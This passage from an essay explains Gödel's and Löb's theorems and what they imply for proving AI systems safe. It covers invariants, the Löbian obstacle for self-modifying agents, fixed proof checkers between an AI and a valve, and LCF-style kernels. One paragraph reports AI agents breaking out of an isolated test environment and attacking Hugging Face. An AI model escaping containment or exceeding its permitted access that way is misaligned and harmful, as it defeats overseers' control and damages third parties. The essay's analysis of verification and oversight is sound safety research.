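| 4 | Con(T) implies not-Prov(G) | Line 3 turned round |
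| 5 | Con(T) implies G | G is equivalent to not-Prov(G) |

If T proved Con(T), line 5 would give it a proof of G, and a consistent T has none.

Proving D3 takes most of the work, and D3 can fail in very weak theories. Paulson produced the first machine-checked proof of the second theorem, after a logician suggested to him that nobody had ever proved it rigorously. Proving both theorems took just under 12,400 lines of Isabelle, including nearly 150 for one seemingly obvious fact about substituting one term into another. He found gaps and small errors even in the very careful text he was following.

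### A program with a safety proof and one without

Suppose a counter starts at 0. At each step it adds 1, or goes back to 0 if it is at 10. The safety claim is that it never exceeds 10, however long it runs.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes the usual way to prove such a claim, which is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start, remains true after every step and rules out the bad outcome. Here, "the count is at most 10" is such a property. It holds at the start, because the count is 0. If the count is 10, the next count is 0, and if it is below 10, the next count is at most 10. By induction on the number of steps, the property always holds.

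Peano arithmetic can express this whole argument. Its incompleteness doesn't affect the argument, because a system that can't prove G can still prove many other statements.

Finding an invariant can take work. Suppose the counter adds 2 at a time and still goes back to 0 only from exactly 10. It is just as safe, since it runs through 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. But not every step preserves "at most 10" now, because a count of 9 would go to 11. The proof also has to establish that the count is never 9, which the invariant "even and at most 10" does. For a large program, finding the invariant is often the hard part, and that difficulty has nothing to do with Gödel's theorems.

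Gödel's theorems do apply to the next program, the searcher. It checks each number 0, 1, 2 and so on to see whether it encodes a T-proof of 0 = 1. If it finds such a proof, it opens a valve that must stay shut. Otherwise it keeps looking forever.

The searcher is safe exactly when T is consistent, and T can prove this equivalence from the way the program works. If T also proved the searcher safe, it would prove Con(T). So a consistent T cannot prove that the searcher is safe, even though it is.

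A stronger system can prove the searcher safe. Set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it proves that the searcher for Peano arithmetic never opens the valve. But if set theory is consistent, it cannot prove that its own searcher is safe. Another remedy is to add Con(T) to T as an axiom. Paulson finds such axioms easy to motivate, because nobody would use T without believing it consistent.

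The problem also disappears if the program stops once it has checked every proof up to some fixed length. If T is consistent, T can prove this version safe, in principle by going through the finitely many cases. The proof can be fairly short. Grobner recalls a 1986 result by Pavel Pudlák, which implies that for Peano arithmetic and set theory the length of the proof need grow only polynomially with the limit on the search, while the number of texts to search grows exponentially.

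Few engineers would write a searcher, and a reviewer who found one could ask for a different design. A more realistic case is an AI system that acts whenever it finds a proof that the action is safe. Löb's theorem, a generalisation of Gödel's second theorem, is an obstacle for such a system.

### Claims about all cases and claims about one

The safety claims for the counter and the searcher are both that nothing bad happens at any step. Logicians call a claim of this form Π₁ ("pi one"). A Π₁ claim is that every case passes some check, which a program can carry out on any single case. A Σ₁ ("sigma one") claim is that at least one case passes such a check.

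"No exploit exists" is a Π₁ claim, because it covers every input and every number of steps. No finite list of examples can establish a Π₁ claim that covers infinitely many cases. "This statement has a proof" is a Σ₁ claim, and a true Σ₁ claim can be established by a single example, which here is a proof.

Kang and Kim use this difference to compare two events from 2026. In July, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model were working on hacking tasks in an isolated test environment, which OpenAI had tested and validated. They got out through the one component with limited internet access, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, OpenAI published more than 700 manuscripts of AI-generated mathematics, many of them with Lean proofs. In both cases a model proposed candidates and kept the ones that passed a check. The attackers needed one working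 exploit and the mathematicians needed one correct proof, but the defenders needed every possible attack to fail.

A better model does not remove this asymmetry. Kang and Kim consider any checker that tries a limited number of candidate exploits and then reports that none exists. If the checker were wrong about only finitely many unsafe programs, adding a table of those exceptions would turn it into an algorithm that correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe. No such algorithm exists, so the checker must be wrong about infinitely many unsafe programs.

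They then define assurance as all-or-nothing, so a system has it if a proof is available and otherwise lacks it. By that standard, ten million passed tests give no assurance about the next input. The standard is too strict for random faults, since a long clean record is good evidence that such faults are rare. It is more reasonable when an attacker is looking for an input that nobody tested.

A proof avoids the asymmetry because it covers every case, and "this program has a safety proof" is itself a Σ₁ claim. The search for a proof may still fail, because in a consistent system no unsafe program has a safety proof, and some safe programs don't have one either.

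If T is consistent, every Π₁ safety claim it proves is true, so a reader can trust these claims without believing that everything T proves is true. Suppose T proved that a program is safe, but the program misbehaved on some input after some number of steps. T would also prove this misbehaviour, because it can be checked by a finite calculation, and so T would be inconsistent.

A consistent system cannot be wrong when it proves that a valve will never open, but it can be wrong when it proves that a backup pump will eventually start. For example, adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic produces a system that, by the second theorem, is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. Yet this system proves that the searcher for Peano arithmetic will one day open the valve, which is false if Peano arithmetic is consistent.

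### Does complexity put a system beyond proof?

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that every fixed verifier has a threshold of Kolmogorov complexity above which it fails to verify some AI behaviour that complies with the rules. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program prints them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of around a million bits.

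Hasan encodes one interaction as a text x, which contains the AI's input, its output and the policy it must obey. The complexity of x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The theorem is that if a formal system T proves only true statements, then for all large enough n it never proves "x complies with the policy, and x has complexity above n". The argument resembles one that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose T proved such a statement for n = 1,000,000. We could write a program that searches all T-proofs for one of that form and prints the x it mentions. The program has to contain the rules of T and the number n. If the rules take 10,000 bits, the program is only slightly longer, because writing down a million takes about 20 bits. This short program would print a text that T had proved needs a program of more than a million bits, so T would have proved a false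 statement.

This is correct, but it concerns proofs that x is both complex and compliant. T fails because it cannot prove that x is complex, but it may easily prove that x complies. Suppose the policy is that the commanded speed must not exceed 50, the input is a million bits of camera noise, and the output is a command to drive at 30. T proves compliance by comparing 30 with 50, however complex the noise. It can do the same for every other compliant interaction under this policy, so the paper's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions is wrong as a general claim.

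The conclusion does hold for some harder properties, such as "this program never opens the valve". A program can list every program that T proves safe, but no program can list exactly the safe ones. If only finitely many safe programs lacked a safety proof in T, they could be added to the list by hand, so infinitely many must lack one. Only finitely many programs have a complexity below any given threshold, so some of these unprovable programs lie above it. Still, their complexity is not what makes them unprovable. The searcher is short and has no safety proof in T, while a program with a million random bits in a table it never reads may have a very easy one.

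The result leaves open whether any particular system can have a proof, and Hasan recommends that each AI output come with its own proof. In the paper's definitions, however, a verifier already receives a proof along with the statement, so attaching proofs does not extend what T can prove. The recommendation is still good, because an AI system that has to supply a proof can often choose an action whose compliance is easy to prove.

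### A correct checker and a consistent logic

Harrison wrote in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* that proving a proof checker consistent requires a logic that goes beyond the checker's own in at least some respects. Paulson thinks this has misled people into believing that a checker can't be verified in its own logic. He distinguishes the correctness of the checker's code from the consistency of the logic.

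Let V be a checker for T. We might want to prove that whenever V accepts a text as a proof, the text is a proof by the rules of T. This claim compares a program with a list of rules, and Gödel's theorems do not prevent T from proving it. Several teams have carried out projects of this kind.

We might also want to prove that V never accepts a proof of 0 = 1. This requires a consistent logic as well as correct code. If V accepts exactly the valid proofs in T, this claim amounts to Con(T), and only a stronger system can prove it.

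Paulson thinks toolmakers should worry about the code and logicians about the logic. Past bugs support this division. Harrison reports that almost all implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives involved renaming variables. A kernel that confuses two variables of the same name breaks the rules of its logic, so a proof that the code follows those rules would rule the bug out. The separation isn't quite complete, since a proof inside T that V is correct gives little assurance if T is inconsistent. But anybody who uses V already relies on the consistency of T.

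### Why a system's own word would not help

T cannot prove Con(T), but even if Gödel had been wrong, such a proof would be poor evidence that T can be trusted. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent, so T would prove Con(T) if T were inconsistent. Given the second theorem, such a proof would be evidence against T, because any system the theorem covers is inconsistent if it proves its own consistency.

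Gödel's result was a more serious problem for David Hilbert's plan to prove strong systems, such as set theory, consistent by weaker means that nobody disputed. Such a proof would have been informative, because someone can doubt set theory without doubting arithmetic. But set theory can prove everything Peano arithmetic can. If Peano arithmetic proved set theory consistent, set theory would prove its own consistency and so, by Gödel's result, would be inconsistent.

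Consistency proofs thus tend to assume more than they establish, and Paulson calls most of them thinly disguised tautologies. Mathematicians accept set theory mainly on intuition and long experience. Kang and Kim reasonably argue that a safety proof is still worthwhile. Each new program otherwise comes with its own untested claim about infinitely many cases, whereas a proof makes that claim depend, as far as the logic goes, on the consistency of a formal system that people have studied for decades and that every other proof in the system also relies on.

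### Artemov's case that consistency is provable after all

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, accepts Gödel's mathematics but denies that it makes consistency unprovable. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2024) treats the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an infinite series of statements, "text 0 is not a proof of 0 = 1", "text 1 is not a proof of 0 = 1" and so on, whereas Con(T) is a single statement about all numbers. Artemov proves the series with what he calls a selector proof. It combines a computable rule, the selector, that takes any number n and produces a proof of the nth statement, with an ordinary proof that the rule always works. Both can be formalized in Peano arithmetic.

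Peano arithmetic cannot define truth for all of its own statements, but it can define truth for statements up to any fixed level of complexity. Roughly, his selector takes a derivation, finds a level high enough to cover every line, and proves that each line is true by the definition for that level. Since 0 = 1 is not true by that definition, it cannot be the last line.

Artemov thinks the single statement Con(T) is too strong a requirement. In some unintended interpretations of Peano arithmetic, an extra "number" satisfies the formula for being a proof of 0 = 1, although it corresponds to no actual text. In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) concludes that consistency in Hilbert's sense is provable within the theory itself, and that this removes a perceived logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves.

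One objection is that the series is too easy to prove. Grobner describes a selector that works for any reasonable system T. Given n, the selector checks whether text n is a proof of 0 = 1. If it isn't, the selector writes out the check as a T-proof that it isn't. If it is, then T proves everything, including that text n is not a proof of 0 = 1. Either way the nth statement has a T-proof, so the selector works even when T is inconsistent.

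Grobner and Artemov both want more from a consistency proof than this trick. Grobner therefore extends Artemov's approach to set theory. The extension uses a selector that picks out the finitely many axioms a derivation uses and appeals to a proof that those axioms are consistent. Artemov also answers the objection that an inconsistent system would prove its own consistency anyway. He says his argument starts as an ordinary mathematical proof, which would fail if the system were inconsistent. Formalising it only confirms that it uses no outside assumptions, and produces a single finite certificate to check.

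The answer explains his aim but gives a doubter little reassurance. The ordinary proof uses the principles of Peano arithmetic, so it won't persuade someone who suspects those principles are inconsistent. Checking the certificate won't help either, because an inconsistent system would also have a certificate that passes the check.

If Peano arithmetic has a selector proof that some system S is consistent, then S is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. Suppose text n were an S-proof of 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic could confirm this by calculation, but the selector would supply a proof in Peano arithmetic that text n is not such a proof, so Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent. A selector proof can be useful when S is the stronger system, and *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) finds infinitely many sound extensions of Peano arithmetic for which such proofs exist. When S is Peano arithmetic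 itself, the proof shows only that Peano arithmetic is consistent if it is consistent.

A selector proof does not make the searcher provably safe either. T can prove that, for each n, it has a proof that the searcher does not open the valve at step n. Concluding that the valve stays shut also requires the premise that T's proofs can be trusted, which T cannot supply. The point about extra numbers does not help, because the claim that the counter never exceeds 10 also covers "all numbers", and nobody considers that claim too strong. Con(T) is true of the ordinary numbers exactly when T is consistent.

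### Which claims about AI follow

Whatever formal system a regulator chose for safety proofs, some safe programs would have no proof of safety in it. Gumbau Mezquita presents this as a dilemma, in which a verifier tied to one system either misses some safety guarantees or issues false certificates. The dilemma follows from Gödel's theorems, and the regulator should prefer to miss some guarantees. Some safe systems would then stay switched off until their builders redesigned them or justified a stronger axiom. It also follows that everyone who relies on a safety proof is trusting axioms that cannot prove their own consistency.

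Some AI systems may still have safety proofs. To use Gödel's theorems against a particular system, a critic would have to show that its safety claim is unprovable in the same way as the searcher's, for instance because it implies Con(T). Gumbau Mezquita shows this for no actual system. Builders also have some control over whether a system's safety can be proved. Kang and Kim advise them to design a system that contains an AI agent so that its safety has a proof before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards.

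Incompleteness rules out a program that settles every mathematical question, but a proof checker only has to check the proofs it is given. Natarajan Shankar used a computer to check a proof of Gödel's first theorem in 1986. *Incompleteness, Undecidability and Automated Proofs* discusses the view of some people that incompleteness prevents computers from doing mathematics.

Gödel's theorems do not show that human reviewers can surpass machines. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human minds must surpass any formal system, because a person can see that G is true while T cannot prove it. But T can prove that Con(T) implies G, as the end of the table above shows. A person who declares G true has assumed that T is consistent, and a program could make the same assumption. For a complicated system, the person's assumption may well be wrong.

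## Löb's theorem and AI systems that must trust their successors

Suppose an AI agent controls a valve and may take an action only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It considers replacing itself with a faster program that follows the same rule. People who trust T's proofs would see nothing wrong with this, but the agent can't prove in T that the replacement is safe, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

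### From Gödel's sentence to Löb's

Löb's theorem concerns statements of the form "if T proves P, then P", which together make up a reflection principle for T. People who rely on T accept all of these statements, since they amount to saying that T's proofs can be trusted. The theorem is that T proves such a statement only if T also proves P.

The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. A mathematician who trusts Peano arithmetic will accept that if Peano arithmetic proves the conjecture, then it is true, even without knowing whether such a proof exists. Peano arithmetic itself can prove this conditional only if it can prove the conjecture. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes the same limit for proof systems in general, which cannot show that their own proofs are trustworthy except for statements they can already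 prove.

The derivation uses the three derivability conditions, D1 to D3, and a new diagonal sentence, Löb's L, which is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Gödel's G is instead equivalent to its own unprovability. The derivation assumes that T proves "Prov(P) implies P".

| Line | What T proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L is equivalent to (Prov(L) implies P) | The construction of L |
| 2 | Prov(L) implies Prov(Prov(L) implies P) | Line 1, with D1 and D2 |
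| 3 | Prov(L) implies (Prov(Prov(L)) implies Prov(P)) | Line 2, with D2 again |
| 4 | Prov(L) implies Prov(Prov(L)) | D3 |
| 5 | Prov(L) implies Prov(P) | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | Prov(L) implies P | Line 5 and the assumption |
| 7 | L | Lines 1 and 6 |
| 8 | Prov(L) | Line 7, with D1 |
| 9 | P | Lines 6 and 8 |

Gödel's second theorem is the case where P is 0 = 1. Since T disproves 0 = 1, the statement "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent in T to Con(T). If T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent.

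### An agent that cannot approve its own replacement

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), connected this theorem to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward way to build one fails, a problem that became known as the Löbian obstacle.

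Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a simple agent of this kind. It has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever component called the suggester, which nobody has to trust. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof in T that the action is at least as good as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and follows the fallback if the proof fails. Its designers can easily argue that this is safe, because the agent departs from the fallback only when T proves that the proposed action is at least as good. If what T proves is true, the agent never does worse than the fallback.

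Now suppose the agent applies the same argument to a successor with the same design. In the valve example, the successor takes an action only if T proves the action safe. To conclude that the successor will behave safely, the agent needs the statement "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe" for every action. By Löb's theorem, T can prove all these statements only if it proves that every action is safe, including opening the valve. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, T would have to prove that the successor's fallback is the worst of all possible policies.

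The agent could avoid this problem by working out exactly what the successor will do. That is practical for a successor as simple as a thermostat, but not for one meant to be cleverer than the agent, because an agent that could predict all its successor's choices would already be as clever. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a later paper by Fallenstein and Soares, calls this the Vingean principle. The agent therefore has to reason about a smarter successor in general terms, such as "it acts only on proofs", and that kind of description leads to Löb's theorem.

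Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same problem. *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* describes it as a learning system that can change all of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, but makes a change only once it has proved that the change is useful. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such a machine cannot prove the consistency of a new version that checks proofs in the same system. The machine also can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than keeping its present code, because it can't rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent. An inconsistent verifier accepts a proof of anything, so by luck it might accept the best possible policy.

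### The button that nobody presses

The missing reflection principle can be added to the agent's system as an axiom stating that the system's own proofs, including those that use the axiom, are true. But by Gödel's second theorem, the resulting system is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with an example that uses no formal logic.

In the procrastination paradox, an agent wants to press a button but doesn't care when. It can press now or wait one step and face the same choice again, with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that a still later self will. Either way the button eventually gets pressed, so the agent concludes that waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way and waits too, so the button is never pressed.

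The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that uses ordinary set theory from completing the argument for waiting, so the agent avoids the mistake and presses the button. A remedy that gives agents more trust in their successors must not give them so much that they put off pressing it.

### The descending tower

T can't prove its own reflection principle, but a stronger system can have it as an axiom. Let T₀ be standard set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the reflection principle for T₀, let T₂ be T₁ plus the reflection principle for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, because T₅ proves that whatever T₄ proves is true. It can't approve a successor that uses T₅, so each generation is one step weaker than its parent.

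| Generation | Proof system | Whose proofs it can vouch for | Successors still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | T₅ | T₄ | 5 |
| 1st successor | T₄ | T₃ | 4 |
| 2nd successor | T₃ | T₂ | 3 |
| 3rd successor | T₂ | T₁ | 2 |
| 4th successor | T₁ | T₀ | 1 |
| 5th successor | T₀ | None in the tower | 0 |

The fifth successor can still act on proofs in set theory, but it can't use this argument to approve a sixth. Fallenstein and Soares start at T₇, which allows seven rewrites, and don't find the solution particularly satisfactory. Even a trivial rewrite counts toward the limit if the agent justifies it this way.

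The limit is less severe than it looks because the designers can start at step one million. Fallenstein and Soares note that all the systems in the tower are consistent if set theory plus one well-known axiom about very large infinite sets is consistent, so starting higher requires no further consistency assumption. Even the last agent in the chain can use all of ordinary set theory, which is more mathematics than an engineer is likely to need.

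An agent can even begin with set theory and work down to weaker systems. Set theory has infinitely many axioms, and *Formalizing the presumption of independence* mentions that set theory can prove any finite set of them consistent. Consistency is enough to trust proofs that something bad never happens. So the agent can approve a successor that uses a large finite set of the axioms, which can approve one that uses a smaller set, and so on. The agent can make this chain as long as it likes by choosing a large enough first set, but that choice limits the chain to a finite length.

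### Chains that do not run out

Parametric polymorphism, a term borrowed from programming languages, replaces the fixed number of steps with an unspecified whole number κ (kappa). In a simple version, all generations use the same system T, and an agent may act only if T proves "nothing bad happens in the next κ steps". Under T's weakened reflection principle, if T proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than zero, then the statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

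This is enough to approve a successor with identical rules. If κ is zero, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the agent checks directly that the one-step handover is safe. The successor will act only on a T-proof that the next κ steps are safe, and by the weakened principle the next κ − 1 steps really are safe. Together with the handover, that makes κ safe steps, which is what the agent had to prove. The successor can use the same argument to approve its own successor, and so on for any number of generations.

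The principle does not make T inconsistent. The principle makes no claim when κ is 0, so all T's theorems are true for κ = 0. That makes the principle true for κ = 1, and so on upwards. People can conclude from this reasoning that the agents are safe for any number of steps. The agents can't, because T doesn't prove that κ is at least 1. A reply in the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explained that such an agent never discovers anything about κ and can always tile, correcting a participant who had assumed that some later agent would find out that κ was too small and stop building successors. The chain of successors can therefore continue indefinitely, but the agents can't establish as much about their own safety as their designers can.

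Another solution keeps the claims at full strength but restricts their form. Fallenstein and Soares report a 2013 result by Fallenstein that there is an endless sequence of systems that prove only true statements, and each system proves that the next one's Π₁ theorems are true. Π₁ theorems are claims that every case passes a check, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" for every t. An agent that uses one system can approve a successor that uses the next, and this can continue indefinitely.

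The restriction leaves out claims that something will eventually happen, so the agent can't use this trust to put off pressing the button. Goals need some reworking to fit, so Fallenstein and Soares discount later benefits to keep the total finite, and then "this action is at least as good as the fallback" also becomes a Π₁ claim. For safety, this is the most attractive of the proof-based remedies, because most of the claims people want proved about a valve or a reactor already have the right form. But the agent needs a new system with specially made axioms for every generation, and somebody has to trust the whole sequence.

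### Replacing proof with probability

People trust their own future judgement without proof that it is sound. They expect it to be right more often than not, especially if they have had time to think. Several researchers have tried to give AI agents this kind of trust.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* introduced an early attempt by Paul Christiano, in which a system assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. According to Fallenstein and Soares, it has the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as the proof-based systems, so switching to probabilities does not solve the problem on its own.

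Logical induction is a more developed attempt. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The prices change daily as a theorem prover supplies new theorems. A process that sets these prices is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The paper shows that a program can meet this condition.

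A logical inductor learns to trust its later prices. Roughly, its price for a statement today, conditional on the statement's price being above 90 cents on some later day, is at least about 90 cents. If this conditional price were regularly too low, a trader could profit from the difference. The theorem blurs the threshold slightly, because with a perfectly sharp threshold, a statement such as "the price of this statement will be below 90 cents" would lead to a contradiction.

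Gödel's theorems still limit what the inductor can conclude. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if T neither proves nor disproves a statement, the probability the inductor assigns to it converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. If T proves only truths, it can neither prove nor disprove its own consistency or the safety of the searcher, which opens the valve only if it finds a contradiction in T. The inductor therefore never becomes certain that the searcher is safe, which seems appropriate.

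The guarantees also concern only the long run. The longer account, *Logical Induction* (2016), proves that an inductor is still a logical inductor even if its beliefs on day 23 are completely ruined, for instance by setting every probability to zero. That is a serious weakness if it decides that day whether to switch on a successor. The self-trust theorem is also about later prices from the same process, whereas a self-improving agent may want a successor that works quite differently.

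*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves tiling results for agents that choose whatever action they expect to have the best outcome. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, so it has no reason to change its own rules. This aim differs from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's, since the theorem doesn't help the agent approve a better successor.

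The most realistic theorem from Demski and colleagues makes strong assumptions. A self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and can't trigger further modifications. The agent must also judge the value of its best future action as accurately as if it knew the action, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They would like to use logical induction to relax this second assumption, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and their decision theory relies heavily on early beliefs. They expect even the improved results would be "woefully unrealistic".

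Another possibility is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief that economists, philosophers and computer scientists use to model agents. These logics include counterparts of D1 to D3 and a principle such as "whatever the agent knows is true" or "the agent never believes a contradiction". Once the language allows sentences that refer to themselves, as L does, Löb's theorem makes these logics inconsistent. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the problem. They model how a rational agent might reason, but nobody has yet shown that they would let an AI system approve a chain of successors.

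*Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that an estimator that weighs rough arguments, rather than accepting only proofs, might be able to trust itself without being blocked by Löb's theorem. It adds that nobody can really investigate this until it is clearer how such an estimator would work.

### Keeping the checker fixed

All these remedies try to let an agent trust proofs it hasn't seen, but often it doesn't need to. If the successor supplies a T-proof that an action is safe, a checker can go through the proof line by line. The proof then establishes that the action is safe, without T having to prove "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe".

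So the designers can put a fixed checker between the AI system and the valve, and let the system rewrite everything else. Successors are then just new suggesters, and the checker judges each of their proposals separately. The rule must allow the system to replace its suggester without a safety proof. If it required one, the system would have to prove something about all the new suggester's future proposals, and the Löbian obstacle would return. The designers can make this exception because they trust T and have satisfied themselves that nothing reaches the valve without passing the checker. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) also mentions restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite.

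*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents a working example in which even changes to the system carry proofs. A person, a language model or a search program proposes a change to a running interpreter (a program that executes other programs) and supplies a Lean proof that programs that already worked will still give the same results. A small trusted gate admits the change only if the proof passes.

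One accepted change lets the interpreter apply a number as a multiplication, so (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because there is no valid proof that it preserves the old results. The changes can continue indefinitely without a descending tower of theories, because each proof covers only one change, and if every change preserves the old results, so does any sequence of them.

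The most obvious drawback of a fixed checker is that the system can't improve the checker, the logic or the definition of "safe" in the way it improves everything else. In Amin's design, the system can change a gate's rules, but only through another gate one level up. Any finite stack of gates, like a tower of AI supervisors, has a top level with nothing above it. To move to a stronger logic, an agent would need people to approve the new axioms. That is slow, but people should arguably keep this decision for themselves.

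The agent also has to prove more about each action. Suppose it controls a robot that is about to enter a narrow tunnel, and the robot will be safe only if a later version of the agent steers well. With a reflection principle, the agent could argue that the later version will act only on safety proofs and so will steer well. Without one, it has to prove that a specific plan works, for instance that the robot can stop at any point and reverse out. A designer can make this a general rule that the agent may act only if a proven way back to safety remains open. This rule suits many machines, but it forbids actions that would turn out well only because a cleverer successor would find a solution later.

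Finally, writing out and checking every proof takes time, which an agent that must react within a millisecond may not have. It can prove in advance that a simple control program is safe, but then it is again relying on successors that it understands in detail.

### Doubts about whether the obstacle matters

AI companies today choose a new model by training and testing it, without asking the old model for a proof that the new one is safe. A theorem about agents that act only on proofs therefore doesn't directly apply to how these companies replace their models. The researchers who worked on the obstacle largely accept this. The abstract in MIRI's *New report* says that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, and Demski and colleagues write that tiling theorems are still far from offering significant practical advice.

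Fallenstein and Soares defend the work on two grounds. They expect a self-improving AI to use something like formal proof when it needs very high confidence in a property of its successor's source code. They also expect similar problems in systems that don't use proofs, and the procrastination paradox in Christiano's probabilistic system is evidence for this. Both points have some force, but a neural network's behaviour is determined mostly by its weights, and a proof about the surrounding source code establishes little about them. A company that wanted its AI to prove a successor safe would first have to define formally what "safe" means for those weights, and would probably get stuck on that well before Löb's theorem became an obstacle.

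Even if an agent relies on proofs, the obstacle blocks only one way of approving a successor, which is to argue that the successor's future proofs will be right because they are proofs in the same system. Engineers who verify programs usually prove what a particular piece of code does instead, and an AI system that writes its own successor can choose code that is easy to reason about. This approach is less convincing for the distant future, because nobody can examine in detail the millionth program in a chain where each program designs the next. Guaranteeing that program's behavior without a fixed checker does require a solution to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's problem.

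## Small checkers and proof certificates

A fixed checker between an AI system and a valve is useful only if people can trust the checker. The system may be huge and incomprehensible, so the checker has to be simple enough for people to understand. Around 1970, the computer scientist Robin Milner and the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn each found a way to get trustworthy results from a large program while having to trust only a small one. Most proof assistants now use at least one of their designs.

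### Only the kernel can create a theorem

Milner built his first proof checker at Stanford in 1972, for the Logic for Computable Functions (LCF). Gordon, in *From LCF to HOL*, describes two problems with it: stored proofs used up the computer's memory, and users could not easily add their own proof commands. According to *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022), the computer had little more than a megabyte of memory, shared by dozens of researchers.

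Milner's next system, built at Edinburgh, stored theorems but discarded their proofs. Gordon compares it to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early steps of a proof to make room for later ones. Without stored proofs, the system needed another way to keep false statements off its list of theorems. Milner used an abstract data type, which is a kind of data that only a fixed set of functions can create. The data type was "theorem", and the functions were the axioms and inference rules of the logic. He designed a programming language, ML, that enforces this by rejecting any program that would create a theorem in another way.

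A kernel for the toy system with the axioms "A" and "A implies B" would need two functions. One takes a statement and returns it as a theorem if it is an axiom. The other takes two theorems, checks that they have the forms "X implies Y" and "X", and returns Y as a theorem. To obtain B, a user's program gets both axioms from the first function and passes them to the second. A buggy program that passes A twice gets an error. Printing the letter B doesn't produce a theorem, because text does not have the type "theorem".

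Users mostly work backwards from what they want to prove, using programs called tactics. Paulson (2017), in *Computational Logic*, gives the example of a statement "P and Q". The kernel function combines the theorems P and Q into the theorem "P and Q", while the tactic splits the goal "P and Q" into the goals P and Q. A mistake in the tactic can prevent a user from getting a theorem, but a mistake in the kernel function can produce a false one. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) points out that all the tactics lie outside the kernel.

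The drawback is that a sceptic has to trust this particular kernel, since it produces no record to check elsewhere. The design also depends on the programming language, because a hole in ML's type rules would let a program forge theorems. Kernels themselves can also have faults. *Isabelle*, an early paper on that system, reports that LCF users found a serious bug every year or so.

### Writing the proof out for a stranger

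De Bruijn started work on Automath around 1967. It is a language for writing mathematics in enough detail for a computer to check. An Automath text is a "book" of lines, and a program checks each line against the ones before it. A line can make an assumption, define something or introduce a primitive notion such as an axiom. A proved theorem counts as a definition because it gives a name to a proof.

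In the 1970s, L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated Edmund Landau's entire textbook on the foundations of analysis into Automath, and a program by I. Zandleven checked the translation. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, count only 26 primitive lines among more than a thousand, so a reader can quickly find what the book takes for granted. An Automath book also does not depend on the program that first checked it. The *aut 4.1 manual* describes a later checker for the same languages, written in C.

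Barendregt and Wiedijk named this idea the de Bruijn criterion in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*. A proof assistant satisfies it if a small independent program can check its proofs, even those that take up megabytes. Paulson notes that someone who completely distrusts a proof can write the checker themselves, and then has to trust only that program and the logic.

In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, de Bruijn did not expect this to give an absolute guarantee. He also preferred an outside opinion to a system's verification of itself. For a similar reason, he disliked programs that fill a gap in a proof and then discard the details. He called them "black box systems" and thought them slightly unethical.

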